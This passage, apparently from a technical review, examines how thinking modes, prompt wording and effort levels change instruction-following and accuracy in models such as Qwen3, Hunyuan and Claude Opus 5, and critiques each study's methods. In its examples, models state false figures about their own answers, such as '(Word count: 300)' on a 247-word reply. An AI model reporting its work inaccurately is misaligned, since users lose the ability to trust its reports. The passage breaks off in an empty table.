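Qwen3-1.7B passed 338 of the 541 prompts with thinking off and 319 with it on. Thinking helped on about 45 prompts and hurt on about 64, so the result changed on about 109 prompts, almost six times the net loss of 19. For Qwen3-14B, thinking helped on about 26 prompts and hurt on about 29, a net loss of three.

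If each of the 109 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a gap of 19 or more would occur about 8% of the time, so the loss for this one model could be chance. All five sizes did worse, which is stronger evidence, but they answered the same prompts and had similar training, so they aren't five independent tests.

The experiment also lacks a baseline for how often results change for trivial reasons, such as a slight rewording of the prompt. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other random seeds, and the effect of thinking on the score varied by at most 0.55 points. But a seed controls random sampling, which greedy decoding doesn't use, so the reruns can't show how much the results would vary under normal use.

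### Planning rules and exact-form rules

To find out which rules were responsible, Senthil Kumar compared pass rates for each of IFEval's 25 rule types across the five Qwen3 models. With thinking on, pass rates consistently fell for nine types, most of which require an exact local form that a single wrong character or word can break. Pass rates rose or held steady for five types, which require the model to count or coordinate something across the whole answer. The other eleven showed no stable pattern.

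| Group | Types of rule | Change with thinking on, all Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Number of words; how often a letter appears; number of highlighted sections; number of placeholders; number of paragraphs, with a given first word in one of them | +5.3 points |
| Exact form | All capitals; all lower case; no commas; quotation marks around the reply; an exact closing phrase; repeating the request; two responses with a set separator; a postscript; a required language | −8.5 points |
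| Neutral | Number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points; JSON; a title; marked sections; required, forbidden or repeated keywords; a choice from given options; how many words are in capitals | +0.6 points |

A plausible reason for the split is that a model can plan for some constraints but not others. Before writing two poems that must total 300 words, for example, it can use its trace to allot 150 words to each. A ban on commas leaves nothing to plan, and the model has to follow it at every word.

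However, Senthil Kumar drew up the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results. Sorting rules by whether they improved or got worse will produce a difference between the two groups even if every change was random. The labels also don't fit every rule neatly. Counting sentences, bullet points or paragraphs seems to need planning, and JSON needs exact form, but all four are in the neutral group.

### The same split in Hunyuan

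The Hunyuan results are the real test of the groups, because Senthil Kumar defined the groups using other models and then kept them fixed. The table shows how many percentage points the pass rate changed when thinking was turned on. Each type of rule counts equally within its group, however many prompts use it.

| Group | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
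| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Exact form | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

With thinking on, all four models did better on planning rules and worse on exact-form rules, though the overall score rose for three of them. The fourth, Hunyuan-7B, scored 63.40% overall in both modes, so its total doesn't show either change.

This is good evidence that the split isn't peculiar to Qwen3, though it covers only one more model family, from one developer, on the same benchmark. The split also doesn't predict every individual result. In the examples that Li and colleagues examined, thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet follow an exact-form rule, ending a letter with an exact phrase.

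### Longer answers as an explanation

Thinking might cause exact-form failures simply by making the final answer longer. If a model has a chance $q$ of slipping at each word, the probability that an answer of $n$ words contains no slip is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With thinking off, Qwen3-1.7B's median answer was 153 words long. Thinking added an average of 67 words to this model's answers, which would bring that length to 220. If the chance of a comma were 0.05% per word, a 153-word answer would have no commas 92.6% of the time, and a 220-word answer would have none 89.6% of the time.

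With thinking on, however, the median answer length rose only for the 1.7B model, by 16 words, and fell by two to nine words for the four larger models. The mean rose for all five, by 11 to 67 words, so a minority of answers must have become much longer.

Senthil Kumar then compared only those pairs of answers whose lengths were similar in the two modes.

| Maximum difference in length | Pairs kept, % | Planning | Exact form | Neutral |
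|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58 | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43 | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24 | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

The loss on exact-form rules shrinks from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, while the gain on planning rules barely changes. Senthil Kumar concludes that length accounts for much, but not all, of the loss.

That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison discards the pairs in which thinking changed the answer most. Senthil Kumar acknowledges this and treats the result as a robustness check, not an estimate of cause and effect. Breaking a rule can also change an answer's length. A reply is shorter if the model fails to repeat a long request or gives one response when the user asked for two. Length matching removes many such failures even though length didn't cause them.

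Reasoning trace length explains even less. Its correlation with compliance was −0.10 for planning rules and +0.18 for exact-form rules, so compliance with exact-form rules was slightly higher when traces were longer, even though thinking reduced it overall.

### Discussing a rule and obeying it

A model could also fail because it never considered the rule. To check, Senthil Kumar split each trace into overlapping passages and scored how relevant each one was to the rule, using a small model trained to match search queries with text. Each trace received the score of its highest-scoring passage. In 49 of 50 random examples, the trace scored higher against its own rule than against a rule from another prompt, so the measure detects what a passage is about.

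Relevance was at most weakly correlated with obeying the rule. The correlation averaged 0.15 for neutral rules, 0.02 for planning rules and −0.05 for exact-form rules. A second measure of similarity gave +0.21 for exact-form rules, so even the direction of the relationship is uncertain for those rules.

Reasoning traces scored highest for relevance, with an average of 2.82, on planning rules that models broke only with thinking on. The average was 1.28 on planning rules that models obeyed only with thinking on. The first group has just 39 cases, but the result would make sense if models discuss a rule at greater length when they find it difficult. That would also hide any benefit of the discussion, because the hardest cases would have both the most relevant traces and the most failures.

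Senthil Kumar calls the general problem an *execution gap*, in which the trace contains a plan but the answer doesn't carry it out. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems about dyed hair totaling at least 300 words. The trace plans at least 150 words for each poem. The answer ends with "(Word count: 300)" but contains 247 words.

In the other example, Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric for evaluating an employee named Clarissa and use the letter *i* fewer than six times. The model checked its planned headings and criteria for the letter, then ended its answer with "Total 'i' count: 5 (under 6)", but the answer contains 69. In the trace, the model finds an *i* in "Teamwork", which has none, and counts one in "Proficiency in tasks", which has three. This isn't really an execution gap, because these miscounts made the plan itself wrong and following it more faithfully would not have helped.

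### Copying internal states between runs

*Activation patching* copies some of a model's internal states from one run into another to see whether they change the outcome. Senthil Kumar used it on 215 cases in which a rule's result differed between modes, 59 with planning rules and 156 with exact-form rules, in four sizes of Qwen3. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt in the mode in which it obeyed the rule, and store the output of each layer's components for every token of the input.
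2. Give it the same prompt in the mode in which it broke the rule, but replace the output of one component in one layer with the stored version.
3. Let the model write a complete new reply, and check whether it now obeys the rule.

For planning rules, the patch copied states from a run with thinking on into a run with thinking off. For exact-form rules, it copied states from a run with thinking off into one with thinking on. On average, a patch restored compliance in 14% to 40% of the planning cases and 32% to 58% of the exact-form cases, depending on model size. Senthil Kumar infers that the information needed for exact-form rules is often already present once the model has read the prompt, while planning rules depend more on the reasoning in the trace.

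The experiment as described has a serious flaw, because the patch should have no effect. Qwen3's internal state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The inputs for the two modes are identical up to and including the marker that opens the reply, after which the thinking-off input adds an empty thinking block. The patch stops at the end of the shorter input, so it covers only the part they share. The stored states should therefore match the ones they replace, apart from rounding errors.

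Some replies may have changed only because the model wrote them again. Under greedy decoding, a tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ. The patched runs were also limited to 4,096 new tokens, which could change the outcome if the original runs had a higher limit.

This explanation fits the results. The component Senthil Kumar patched and its depth in the network made almost no difference. When any patch restored a rule, more than three-quarters of the patches tried on that case did so. The explanation could also explain why exact-form rules recovered more often. Those reruns had thinking on, so the model wrote a trace before its answer and had more chances to diverge.

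Rerunning the failed prompts without a patch would show whether the patch made them pass. If many passed anyway, the patching results would not be evidence of where the model stores information about rules, and some of the changes between modes in the main experiment would also be ordinary variation between runs.

### Greedy decoding and missing traces

Greedy decoding made the comparison simpler, but it may have put the runs with thinking on at a disadvantage. Qwen's *Quickstart* guide says not to use it in thinking mode because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions", and gives no such warning for non-thinking mode.

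Alibaba tested the same five models on IFEval with the kind of sampling it recommends, and its scores move in the opposite direction. All figures below are strict prompt-level scores.

| Model | Alibaba, off | Alibaba, on | Change, Alibaba | Change, Senthil Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 72.5 | +4.3 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 81.9 | +0.7 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 85.0 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
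| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 85.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 85.0 | +1.8 | −2.2 |

Senthil Kumar's scores are lower than Alibaba's in both modes, by 6 to 8 points with thinking off and 9 to 14 with it on. The larger gap with thinking on fits the warning, but the decoding method in thinking mode can't explain the gap with thinking off, so something else must differ too. Alibaba penalised repeated tokens only with thinking off, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking either. The small average loss in Qwen3 may therefore not be a property of the models themselves. These totals also can't show whether the split between planning and exact-form rules would remain at the recommended settings.

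Endless repetition could also distort the split. The five Qwen3 models were tested on 834 rules each, or 4,170 cases, but Senthil Kumar's analysis of the traces counts only 3,868 cases with a valid trace. If some of the missing traces lacked a closing marker, the scoring software may have treated them as answers. The code for the patching experiment removes a trace only if it has both an opening and a closing marker. A long, unfinished trace would break a ban on commas or a closing-phrase rule but easily meet a minimum word count, matching the reported split.

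The answer lengths limit how much runaway traces could explain. Qwen3-1.7B's average increase of 67 words over 541 prompts comes to about 36,000 words, the equivalent of a dozen runaway traces of 3,000 words each. Those traces could account for a good part of its net loss of 19 prompts. Qwen3-14B's average increase of 11 words allows for only about two such traces, but thinking hurt that model on 29 prompts. So unless the length figures leave out unfinished traces, such traces can't be the main cause of the losses in the larger models.

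### JSON, lists and palindromes

Other 2026 comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off also found effects in both directions, sometimes much larger ones. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that turn spoken-style requests into JSON commands for devices in a building. In two tests, thinking raised Gemma-4-E2B's share of valid outputs by 12.0 and 5.3 percentage points but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 19.1 and 27.6.

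After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on this task, thinking no longer lowered its scores and raised them by up to 1.6 points, but it also increased response time by 58% to 118% and energy use by 79% to 152%. Training on the required format can thus remove a thinking penalty of 20 points or more in a small model, although thinking then adds little benefit for this application.

The results differ again for lists. In *ListQA* (2026), Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked models factual questions with several answers, such as which songs received a particular nomination. Some questions called for a flat list and others for a nested one with details under each item. Thinking improved factual accuracy in every model they tested with thinking both on and off. It slightly lowered format compliance in three closed models and raised it sharply in five open-weight ones.

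Many models used nested lists whether or not the question called for them. With thinking off, Qwen3-Next-80B had the right format on 85.1% of the questions that needed a nested list and only 7.8% of those that needed a flat one. Such a model could gain a lot by deciding on the structure before it writes, so the result is compatible with Senthil Kumar's idea of planning. But the format score also requires at least three items, so a model that recalls more facts after thinking can score higher on format for that reason alone.

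In *SyntaxBench*, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse on palindromes, where success depends on exact characters. The scoring program could read every answer, so unfinished or garbled output can't explain the drop. Gemma4-31B showed no comparable loss, so thinking doesn't always make exact form harder for a model.

In programming, thinking can also reduce one kind of error while increasing others. *IndustryCode* (2026) reports that when thinking was turned on in ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, reasoning failures fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, but syntax errors rose from 4.4% to 9.4% and confusion about the context rose from 1.9% to 29.2%. These results cover only one model, and most of the error categories concern the program's content more than its form.

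### Untidy answers with thinking off

A model can break fewer explicit rules with thinking off and still write messier answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 model configurations 2,415 questions about images, with thinking on and off. A judge model checked the final answers for four faults: leaked reasoning, needless repetition, contradictions, and reasoning that only appears to support the conclusion. Faults were more common with thinking off, by up to 49 percentage points.

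The size of that gap reflects how Wang and colleagues built the test. They looked for recurring faults, focusing particularly on difficult answers written with thinking off, then collected more prompts of the same kind. They describe the result as a stress test, not a measure of how often such faults occur in normal use. Leaked reasoning and repetition were the most common faults, and the judge identified them more reliably than the other two.

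The problem comes partly from training. In two small Qwen3-VL models, adding a penalty for these faults during reinforcement learning reduced the share of faulty answers with thinking off by 13 and 14 percentage points, compared with rewarding only correctness. Overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

### When a format rule lowers accuracy

Format rules can also make answers less accurate, and thinking often reduces this loss. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open-weight models to answer mathematics, science and logic questions either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. With thinking off, the format requests lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 5 points in science, 8 in mathematics and 11 on logic puzzles. With thinking on, they did not lower its accuracy on average.

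The likely reason is that a model with thinking off works through the problem in its visible answer. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free one, and correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot. With thinking on, the model works through the problem in the trace, which stayed about the same length across formats. Forcing valid output by restricting which tokens the model could choose did not restore the lost accuracy.

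Lee and colleagues also tested a second method, which doesn't need a reasoning trace. They let the model answer freely, then asked it in a separate request to put the answer into the required format. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and rarely made results worse, but it required a second call to the model. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a specific format, even with thinking off, as long as the software didn't also restrict their choice of tokens.

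The benefit of thinking did not extend to prose. Asking for LaTeX lowered the judged quality of Qwen3-32B's writing by 6.8 points with thinking off and 8.4 with it on. The loss remained when the researchers removed the markup before scoring, so the markup itself did not fully explain the lower scores.

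## Experiments on the wording of requests to think more

Lei and colleagues found that "Think step by step" often brings back visible reasoning when thinking is off. It's less clear what the instruction adds when a model already writes a long trace before it answers.

### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to o-series models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises against telling them to "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning". These models reason anyway, and OpenAI warns that this can sometimes make them perform worse. The guide does suggest encouraging a model to keep reasoning until its answer meets specific success criteria. For the newer GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters".

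Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that a request such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's guidance, because OpenAI compares a request to think with no request, while Anthropic compares a general request with a detailed one. "Think thoroughly" could work better than a plan and still not improve a prompt that has neither.

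Anthropic also suggests asking Claude to check its answer against stated criteria before finishing. Anthropic says this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics, but recommends removing such instructions for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work. For Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes thinks too much, it suggests telling the model to choose an approach and commit to it. Neither company's guide gives figures for the effect of any of these instructions.

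### Three requests in a chemistry experiment

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, tested instructions much like these. Their model had to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from its starting materials. It read and wrote molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. An answer was correct only if it described the same molecule as the recorded product.

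The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, which got 1.2% of the reactions right, and trained it in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on 40,000 reasoning traces from a larger model, Kimi K3. They then trained it on its own correct attempts, and finally trained it to prefer its correct attempts over its incorrect ones. Its accuracy was 31.0% after the first stage, 38.9% after the second and 42.8% after the third.

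After each stage, they gave the model 5,000 test reactions, with eight attempts at each, under four conditions. The control was the ordinary prompt. The other three conditions added an instruction to the end of the user's message:

- "Commit" told the model to settle on its first well-supported conclusion.
- "Consider alternatives" asked it to weigh at least two possible products and look for mistakes.
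- "Think more" asked it to work "carefully and at length" and check its product against the starting materials.

The table shows the control's accuracy and how many percentage points each instruction added or removed.

| Instruction | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Average trace at each stage, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 29.0% | 38.8% | 41.3% | 488, 469, 475 |
| Commit | −1.03 | −0.82 | −0.49 | 451, 432, 437 |
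| Consider alternatives | +0.14 | −0.69 | −0.46 | 516, 496, 505 |
| Think more | −0.90 | −0.26 | −0.42 | 651, 608, 612 |

"Think more" made the traces about 30% longer but did not improve accuracy at any stage. The loss of 0.90 points at the first stage is unlikely to be chance, since the standard errors are about a quarter of a point, but the losses at the other two stages could be.

"Commit" and "think more" are opposite instructions, yet each lowered accuracy by about a point at the first stage. Aneesh and colleagues suggest that moving the model away from its trained way of reasoning slightly reduces accuracy in either direction. Alternatively, any unfamiliar sentence at the end of the prompt might have had the same effect. A control with an irrelevant extra sentence would help distinguish between these explanations.

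The ordinary prompt already listed four steps for solving the problem and told the model to revise its reasoning if the product looked implausible. The experiment therefore measures what a second request to think more adds to an existing one.

### Unreadable answers and wrong answers

At the first stage, the loss came from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. If $r$ is the share of answers that it can parse and $c$ is the share of those that are correct, then

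$$\text{accuracy} = r \times c.$$

"Think more" raised accuracy among parsable answers by 1.15 points but lowered overall accuracy, so the model must have produced fewer parsable answers. The paper doesn't report $r$ for each instruction, but if the published figures combine as in this formula, $r$ fell by roughly five to seven points.

A model that finds the right product but leaves out the answer tags scores zero, just like a model that picks the wrong reaction, but the two failures need different remedies. A developer could fix the first with a better parser or a second attempt, while the second requires a model that is better at chemistry. An invalid SMILES string can be either kind of failure, since a missing bracket is a writing error and an atom with too many bonds is a chemistry error.

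The 1.15-point gain does not show that "think more" improved the reasoning. The instruction also affects which answers are parsable, so accuracy among parsable answers can be measured on different sets of problems with and without it. Suppose a model gets 250 of 500 easy reactions right and 40 of 500 hard ones, for an accuracy of 29.0%. Now suppose an instruction leaves the reasoning unchanged but makes 50 answers to hard reactions unparsable, including four correct ones. Overall accuracy drops to 28.6%, but accuracy among the 950 parsable answers rises to 30.1%, an apparent gain of 1.1 points that comes entirely from dropping hard reactions.

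Comparing each reaction with itself under both prompts would reduce this bias but not remove it. Among the eight attempts at one reaction, those with muddled reasoning may be less likely to be correct and also less likely to be parsable. The gain is also only weakly significant (p = 0.038), and it would not remain significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers applied to their main results. A better test would put every answer into valid notation in a separate step, as Lee and colleagues did with JSON and other formats.

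Among parsable answers, the differences at the second and third stages were negative or not significant, so unparsable answers don't explain the lack of a general benefit from thinking more.

The scoring rule had a much larger effect than any of the instructions. The scoring program accepted an answer even if the model had written it inside a reasoning trace that it never closed, which happened in 18.5% of responses after the third stage of training. When Aneesh and colleagues counted only text after the closing marker, accuracy at that stage fell from 42.8% to 34.9%, and the gain from the stage shrank from 3.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.4. An application that discards everything before the closing marker would get the lower accuracy.

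### What the extra reasoning contained

Before its chemistry training, Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace. It was then trained on traces from Kimi K3, only 11% of which contained such a phrase. After this training, Qwen3-8B had learned to reason in a single pass and used these phrases in 13% of its traces.

At the first stage, "consider alternatives" raised the frequency of these phrases from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens. But the share of traces that moved from one candidate structure to another was 7.8%, compared with 8.0% without the instruction, even though the model was asked for at least two possible products. With "think more", the share was 9.6%. The model may have described some alternatives in words, which this count would miss. Still, most of the added text evidently did not lead the model to write down a different molecule.

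This makes the experiment weak evidence about models that have learned to backtrack and check their work. The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model, which reached 79.6% accuracy, but they didn't test the instructions on it.

Extra computation did help the small model when used for separate attempts. At the first stage, taking the most common answer from three attempts raised accuracy from 28.7% to 35.4%, and taking it from nine raised accuracy to 46.1%.

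### Asking for a second look

The researchers also sent a follow-up message after the model's first answer. In the neutral version, they asked the model to review its work and either keep or change its answer. At the first stage, the model changed 5.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 1.3% of its wrong answers, so accuracy fell from 28.7% to 28.0%. The losses at the later stages were about half a percentage point.

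Other versions of the request suggested that the model had made a mistake. Compared with the neutral review, asking the model to double-check because "there may be an issue" lowered the score by 0.3 points at the first stage and 2.1 at the third. Telling the model that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it was, lowered the score by 3.7 and 9.2 points. The model may therefore take a request to double-check as a sign that its answer is wrong, as well as a prompt to think further.

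Anthropic recommends putting a request to self-check in the original prompt, along with criteria to check against. These results don't contradict that advice, because the chemistry model received no criteria and had to review its answer without its earlier reasoning trace, which the chat template had removed.

### Graded instructions and intermediate lengths

An instruction might fail to help because it asks for too much reasoning or too little. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, argue that each task has an optimal length. They treat answering a question as choosing one of $N$ possible answers. A model can make this choice all at once or split it into $n$ smaller choices with $m$ options each, so that $m^n = N$. Their upper bound on the error is then proportional to

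$$n\,m^{2/d} = n\,N^{2/(dn)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. Adding steps makes each choice easier but creates more opportunities for mistakes. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $d = 2$, the formula gives 1,000 for one step, 30 for three, 19 for seven and 23 for fourteen. The minimum is at

$$n^* = \frac{2}{d}\ln N,$$

or about seven steps in this example.

The argument assumes that a mistake at any step ruins the answer, but reasoning models often correct earlier mistakes in later steps. The formula leaves out these corrections, so it may underestimate the value of a long trace.

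To test the prediction on existing models, Nadgir and colleagues wrote five system prompts, each asking for more thorough reasoning than the last. The first asked the model to show only the important steps, and the second asked for every step. The third also asked the model to check each step, the fourth to explain each step, and the fifth to check a second time. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and they tested DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. They repeated each condition five times.

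Qwen2.5 made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on both sets. On AIME, the researchers sorted the problems into four groups by how much reasoning the model used. Three groups had an intermediate optimum, but the group with the longest reasoning had no clear one. The researchers chose the group boundaries to give the clearest signal, which makes the AIME pattern less convincing.

The worked examples also changed with each system prompt, and the most thorough examples were repetitive. One divides 48 by 2, checks that the result is 24, then checks it again. The model may have copied this repetition, so the rise in errors can't be attributed to the instruction's wording alone. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their results on real models don't definitively prove that an optimal length exists.

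Neither model was trained to write a separate reasoning trace, so these prompts changed the length of the visible solution. On a reasoning model, the same prompts might lengthen the trace, the answer or both.

### Questions without a settled answer

The best reasoning length may also depend on whether the question has a definite answer. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, preregistered the prediction that longer reasoning would hurt when a model can't tell how reliable its own evidence is. One of the paper's examples is a hospital with a single ventilator and two patients with identical clinical profiles. The experiment asked seven models to answer 45 questions with no reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or reasoning of any length. Five repetitions produced 7,875 responses in total.

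On questions with uncertain answers, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). Comparable questions with definite answers showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the more capable open-weight models, weaker in two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two least capable models.

Bogdan based the main test on the length requested, not the number of steps the model wrote, which is sound because hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning anyway. But scoring is less straightforward here than in mathematics, because "accuracy" on a moral dilemma or an open-ended forecast depends on what the scorer accepts as a good answer. A long response that weighs several positions may lose marks for not committing to one.

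### How surrounding text shortens the trace

Text unrelated to thinking can change trace length more than a request to think does. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before a mathematics problem. They also tried adding a second problem to the same message, or placing the problem after an unrelated exchange.

Five reasoning models were tested on 400 olympiad problems and on GPQA-Diamond. Their reasoning traces became shorter in every case, by up to 74%, except that Kimi K2 Thinking's traces grew by 3% when an olympiad problem followed an unrelated exchange. Putting the plays before the olympiad problems shortened traces by 14% to 51% and lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

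The subject of the added text hardly mattered. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, the trace lengths and scores of two models barely changed.

The added text mostly shortened the reasoning after the model's first candidate answer. On MATH500, Qwen3-32B wrote that answer after 797 tokens without the added text and 698 with it. The rest of the trace shrank from about 2,620 tokens to 1,680, so the model mainly did less checking.

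In a further test, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. The model ended its trace in 21% of cases without added text in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of added text. The word "wait" also appeared about half as often with the added text. The traces were identical up to the cut, so the difference must come from the prompt.

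The researchers then tried to counter the effect with a strongly worded request, using the paragraph DeepSeek wrote for its own maximum effort setting. They put it in the user's message to three models from other developers, for which it is an ordinary request to think.

| Model | Problem | Accuracy, standard → maximum effort request, % | Trace, standard → maximum effort request, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
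| Qwen3.5-27B | Alone | 74.5 → 74.4 | 28,771 → 28,755 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | After Shakespeare | 67.8 → 70.5 | 16,415 → 15,960 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Alone | 72.7 → 73.8 | 9,240 → 10,624 |
| Gemma 4 31B | After Shakespeare | 67.0 → 70.9 | 6,252 → 7,198 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Alone | 73.8 → 73.9 | 24,180 → 27,525 |
| gpt-oss-120b | After Shakespeare | 64.0 → 61.8 | 11,876 → 13,494 |

When problems were given on their own, the paragraph made Gemma's and gpt-oss's traces about 15% longer and left Qwen's unchanged. Accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points, or about four problems. Gpt-oss was already set to very high effort, which may have limited the request's effect.

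After Shakespeare, the request to think more raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.9 points and Qwen's by 2.7 but lowered gpt-oss's by 2.2. Qwen's traces became slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain its gain. These differences amount to 9 to 16 problems, and Rodionov and colleagues reported the best of several wordings they tried, so the results give little reason to expect a reliable benefit. Even with the request, gpt-oss's traces were still 51% shorter after Shakespeare than without it.

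The standard prompt already asked the models to "reason step-by-step", so this experiment, like the chemistry study, compares a stronger request with a weaker one. It doesn't directly test OpenAI's claim that "think step by step" is unnecessary.

### Forcing another check

Adding words to a model's reasoning trace is more forceful than putting a request in the prompt. Rodionov and colleagues took the traces that two models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." at the end. The models then continued, with the plays either left in the prompt or removed.

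| Model | After Shakespeare, % | "Wait", plays kept, % | "Wait", plays removed, % | Problem alone, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 74.5 |

With the plays still in the prompt, the extra check recovered only 1.3 points for Gemma and 0.7 for Qwen. Removing the plays helped Gemma much more, bringing it within a point of its score on the problem alone. Developers may therefore gain more from removing irrelevant text from the prompt than from asking the model to think harder.

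Trace length doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on examples that included irrelevant text. This taught the model to keep writing, but the additional reasoning was less effective. On MATH500, after 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, its traces averaged 2,606 tokens, close to the 2,869 it wrote without the conversation, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%.

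Long system prompts may have a similar effect, though Rodionov and colleagues didn't test them. Anthropic, however, reports that large or complex system prompts can make Claude think more often. Both could be true, because a prompt full of instructions gives the model more to consider than a Shakespeare play does, and a model can think more often while writing less each time.

### System prompt or user message

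The experiments placed their requests in different parts of the input.

| Experiment | Position of the request |
|---|---|
| Aneesh and colleagues, three instructions | End of the user's message |
| Aneesh and colleagues, reviews and feedback | A second user message |
| Nadgir and colleagues, five levels of thoroughness | System prompt |
| Rodionov and colleagues, maximum effort | User's message, before the problem |
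| Rodionov and colleagues, "Wait" | Inside the reasoning trace |

None of these three studies tested the same sentence in two positions. Comparing results across the table can't isolate the effect of position, because the models, tasks and wording also differ. The only results for system prompts come from two models without a trained thinking mode and from prompts with different worked examples.

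A direct test would place the same one-sentence request in the system prompt, before the question, or after the question, and keep everything else unchanged. It would also need a version with no request and one with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Long conversations would be especially useful to test because the system prompt stays at the beginning while the text after it grows. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning traces get shorter as unrelated exchanges accumulate, and a request at the start might also lose any influence it had.

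## Measurements of answer quality across effort levels

Written instructions to think harder did little for the accuracy of models that already reason. Raising the effort level should do more, because developers train models to respond to it, and it usually does. Scores tend to rise from low to high effort, but each extra point takes more reasoning than the last, and near the top of the scale the changes are often too small to interpret.

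### Claude Opus 5 at four effort levels

The clearest recent series of measurements comes from *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models as *agents* in Minecraft worlds where volunteers have rebuilt real places such as the White House and Hagia Sophia. An agent takes an action, observes the result and decides what to do next. Each of the 180 tasks lists up to 12 stops. The model succeeds only if it visits all of them in order and then reports that it has finished.

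The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, with the same tasks and tools at every level.

| Effort | Tasks completed, % | Output tokens per task | Added tokens per added point | Distance travelled, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35.0 | 73,200 | – | 4,454 |
| Medium | 39.4 | 101,500 | 6,400 | 3,311 |
| High | 44.4 | 144,800 | 8,700 | 2,922 |
| Max | 50.6 | 249,900 | 17,200 | 2,020 |

Opus 5 wrote 28,300 more tokens per task at medium effort than at low, and its completion rate rose by 4.44 percentage points, so each additional point took about 6,400 more tokens per task. From high to max effort, each additional point took 17,200 more tokens per task, 2.7 times as many.

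That doesn't mean the gains were drying up. If $S$ is the success rate and $T$ the number of output tokens, the gain per doubling of output is

$$\frac{S_2 - S_1}{\log_2(T_2/T_1)},$$

which comes to 9.4 points for the first step, 9.8 for the second and 7.8 for the third. Opus 5 was still improving at max effort, and nearly as fast per doubling. The price per point rises mainly because each doubling is bigger than the one before.

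The three steps are gains of only 8, 9 and 11 tasks. With 180 tasks, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so any single step could be due to chance. The total rise of 15.6 points is about three standard errors of the difference, so it is much less likely to be chance. On the 55 indoor tasks, medium effort succeeded on two fewer tasks than low effort.

The extra tokens went mostly into longer thinking per move. Opus 5 took only 11% more turns at max than at low, but wrote about three times as much per turn and walked less than half as far. The cost per task rose from $10.47 to $19.21, a smaller proportional increase than in output, probably because much of the cost is for text that the model reads.

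The model mattered more than the effort level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at medium effort, completed 85.6% of the tasks with 10,300 output tokens per task, about 1/24 as many as Opus 5 used at max effort.

### The last step up

The top effort settings look less worthwhile on question sets. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared effort levels within three models, using scores mostly from the testing company Artificial Analysis. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields. The token multiples in the last column are calculated from the paper's efficiency scores.

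| Model | Test | Step | Change in score, points | Tokens, as a multiple of the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
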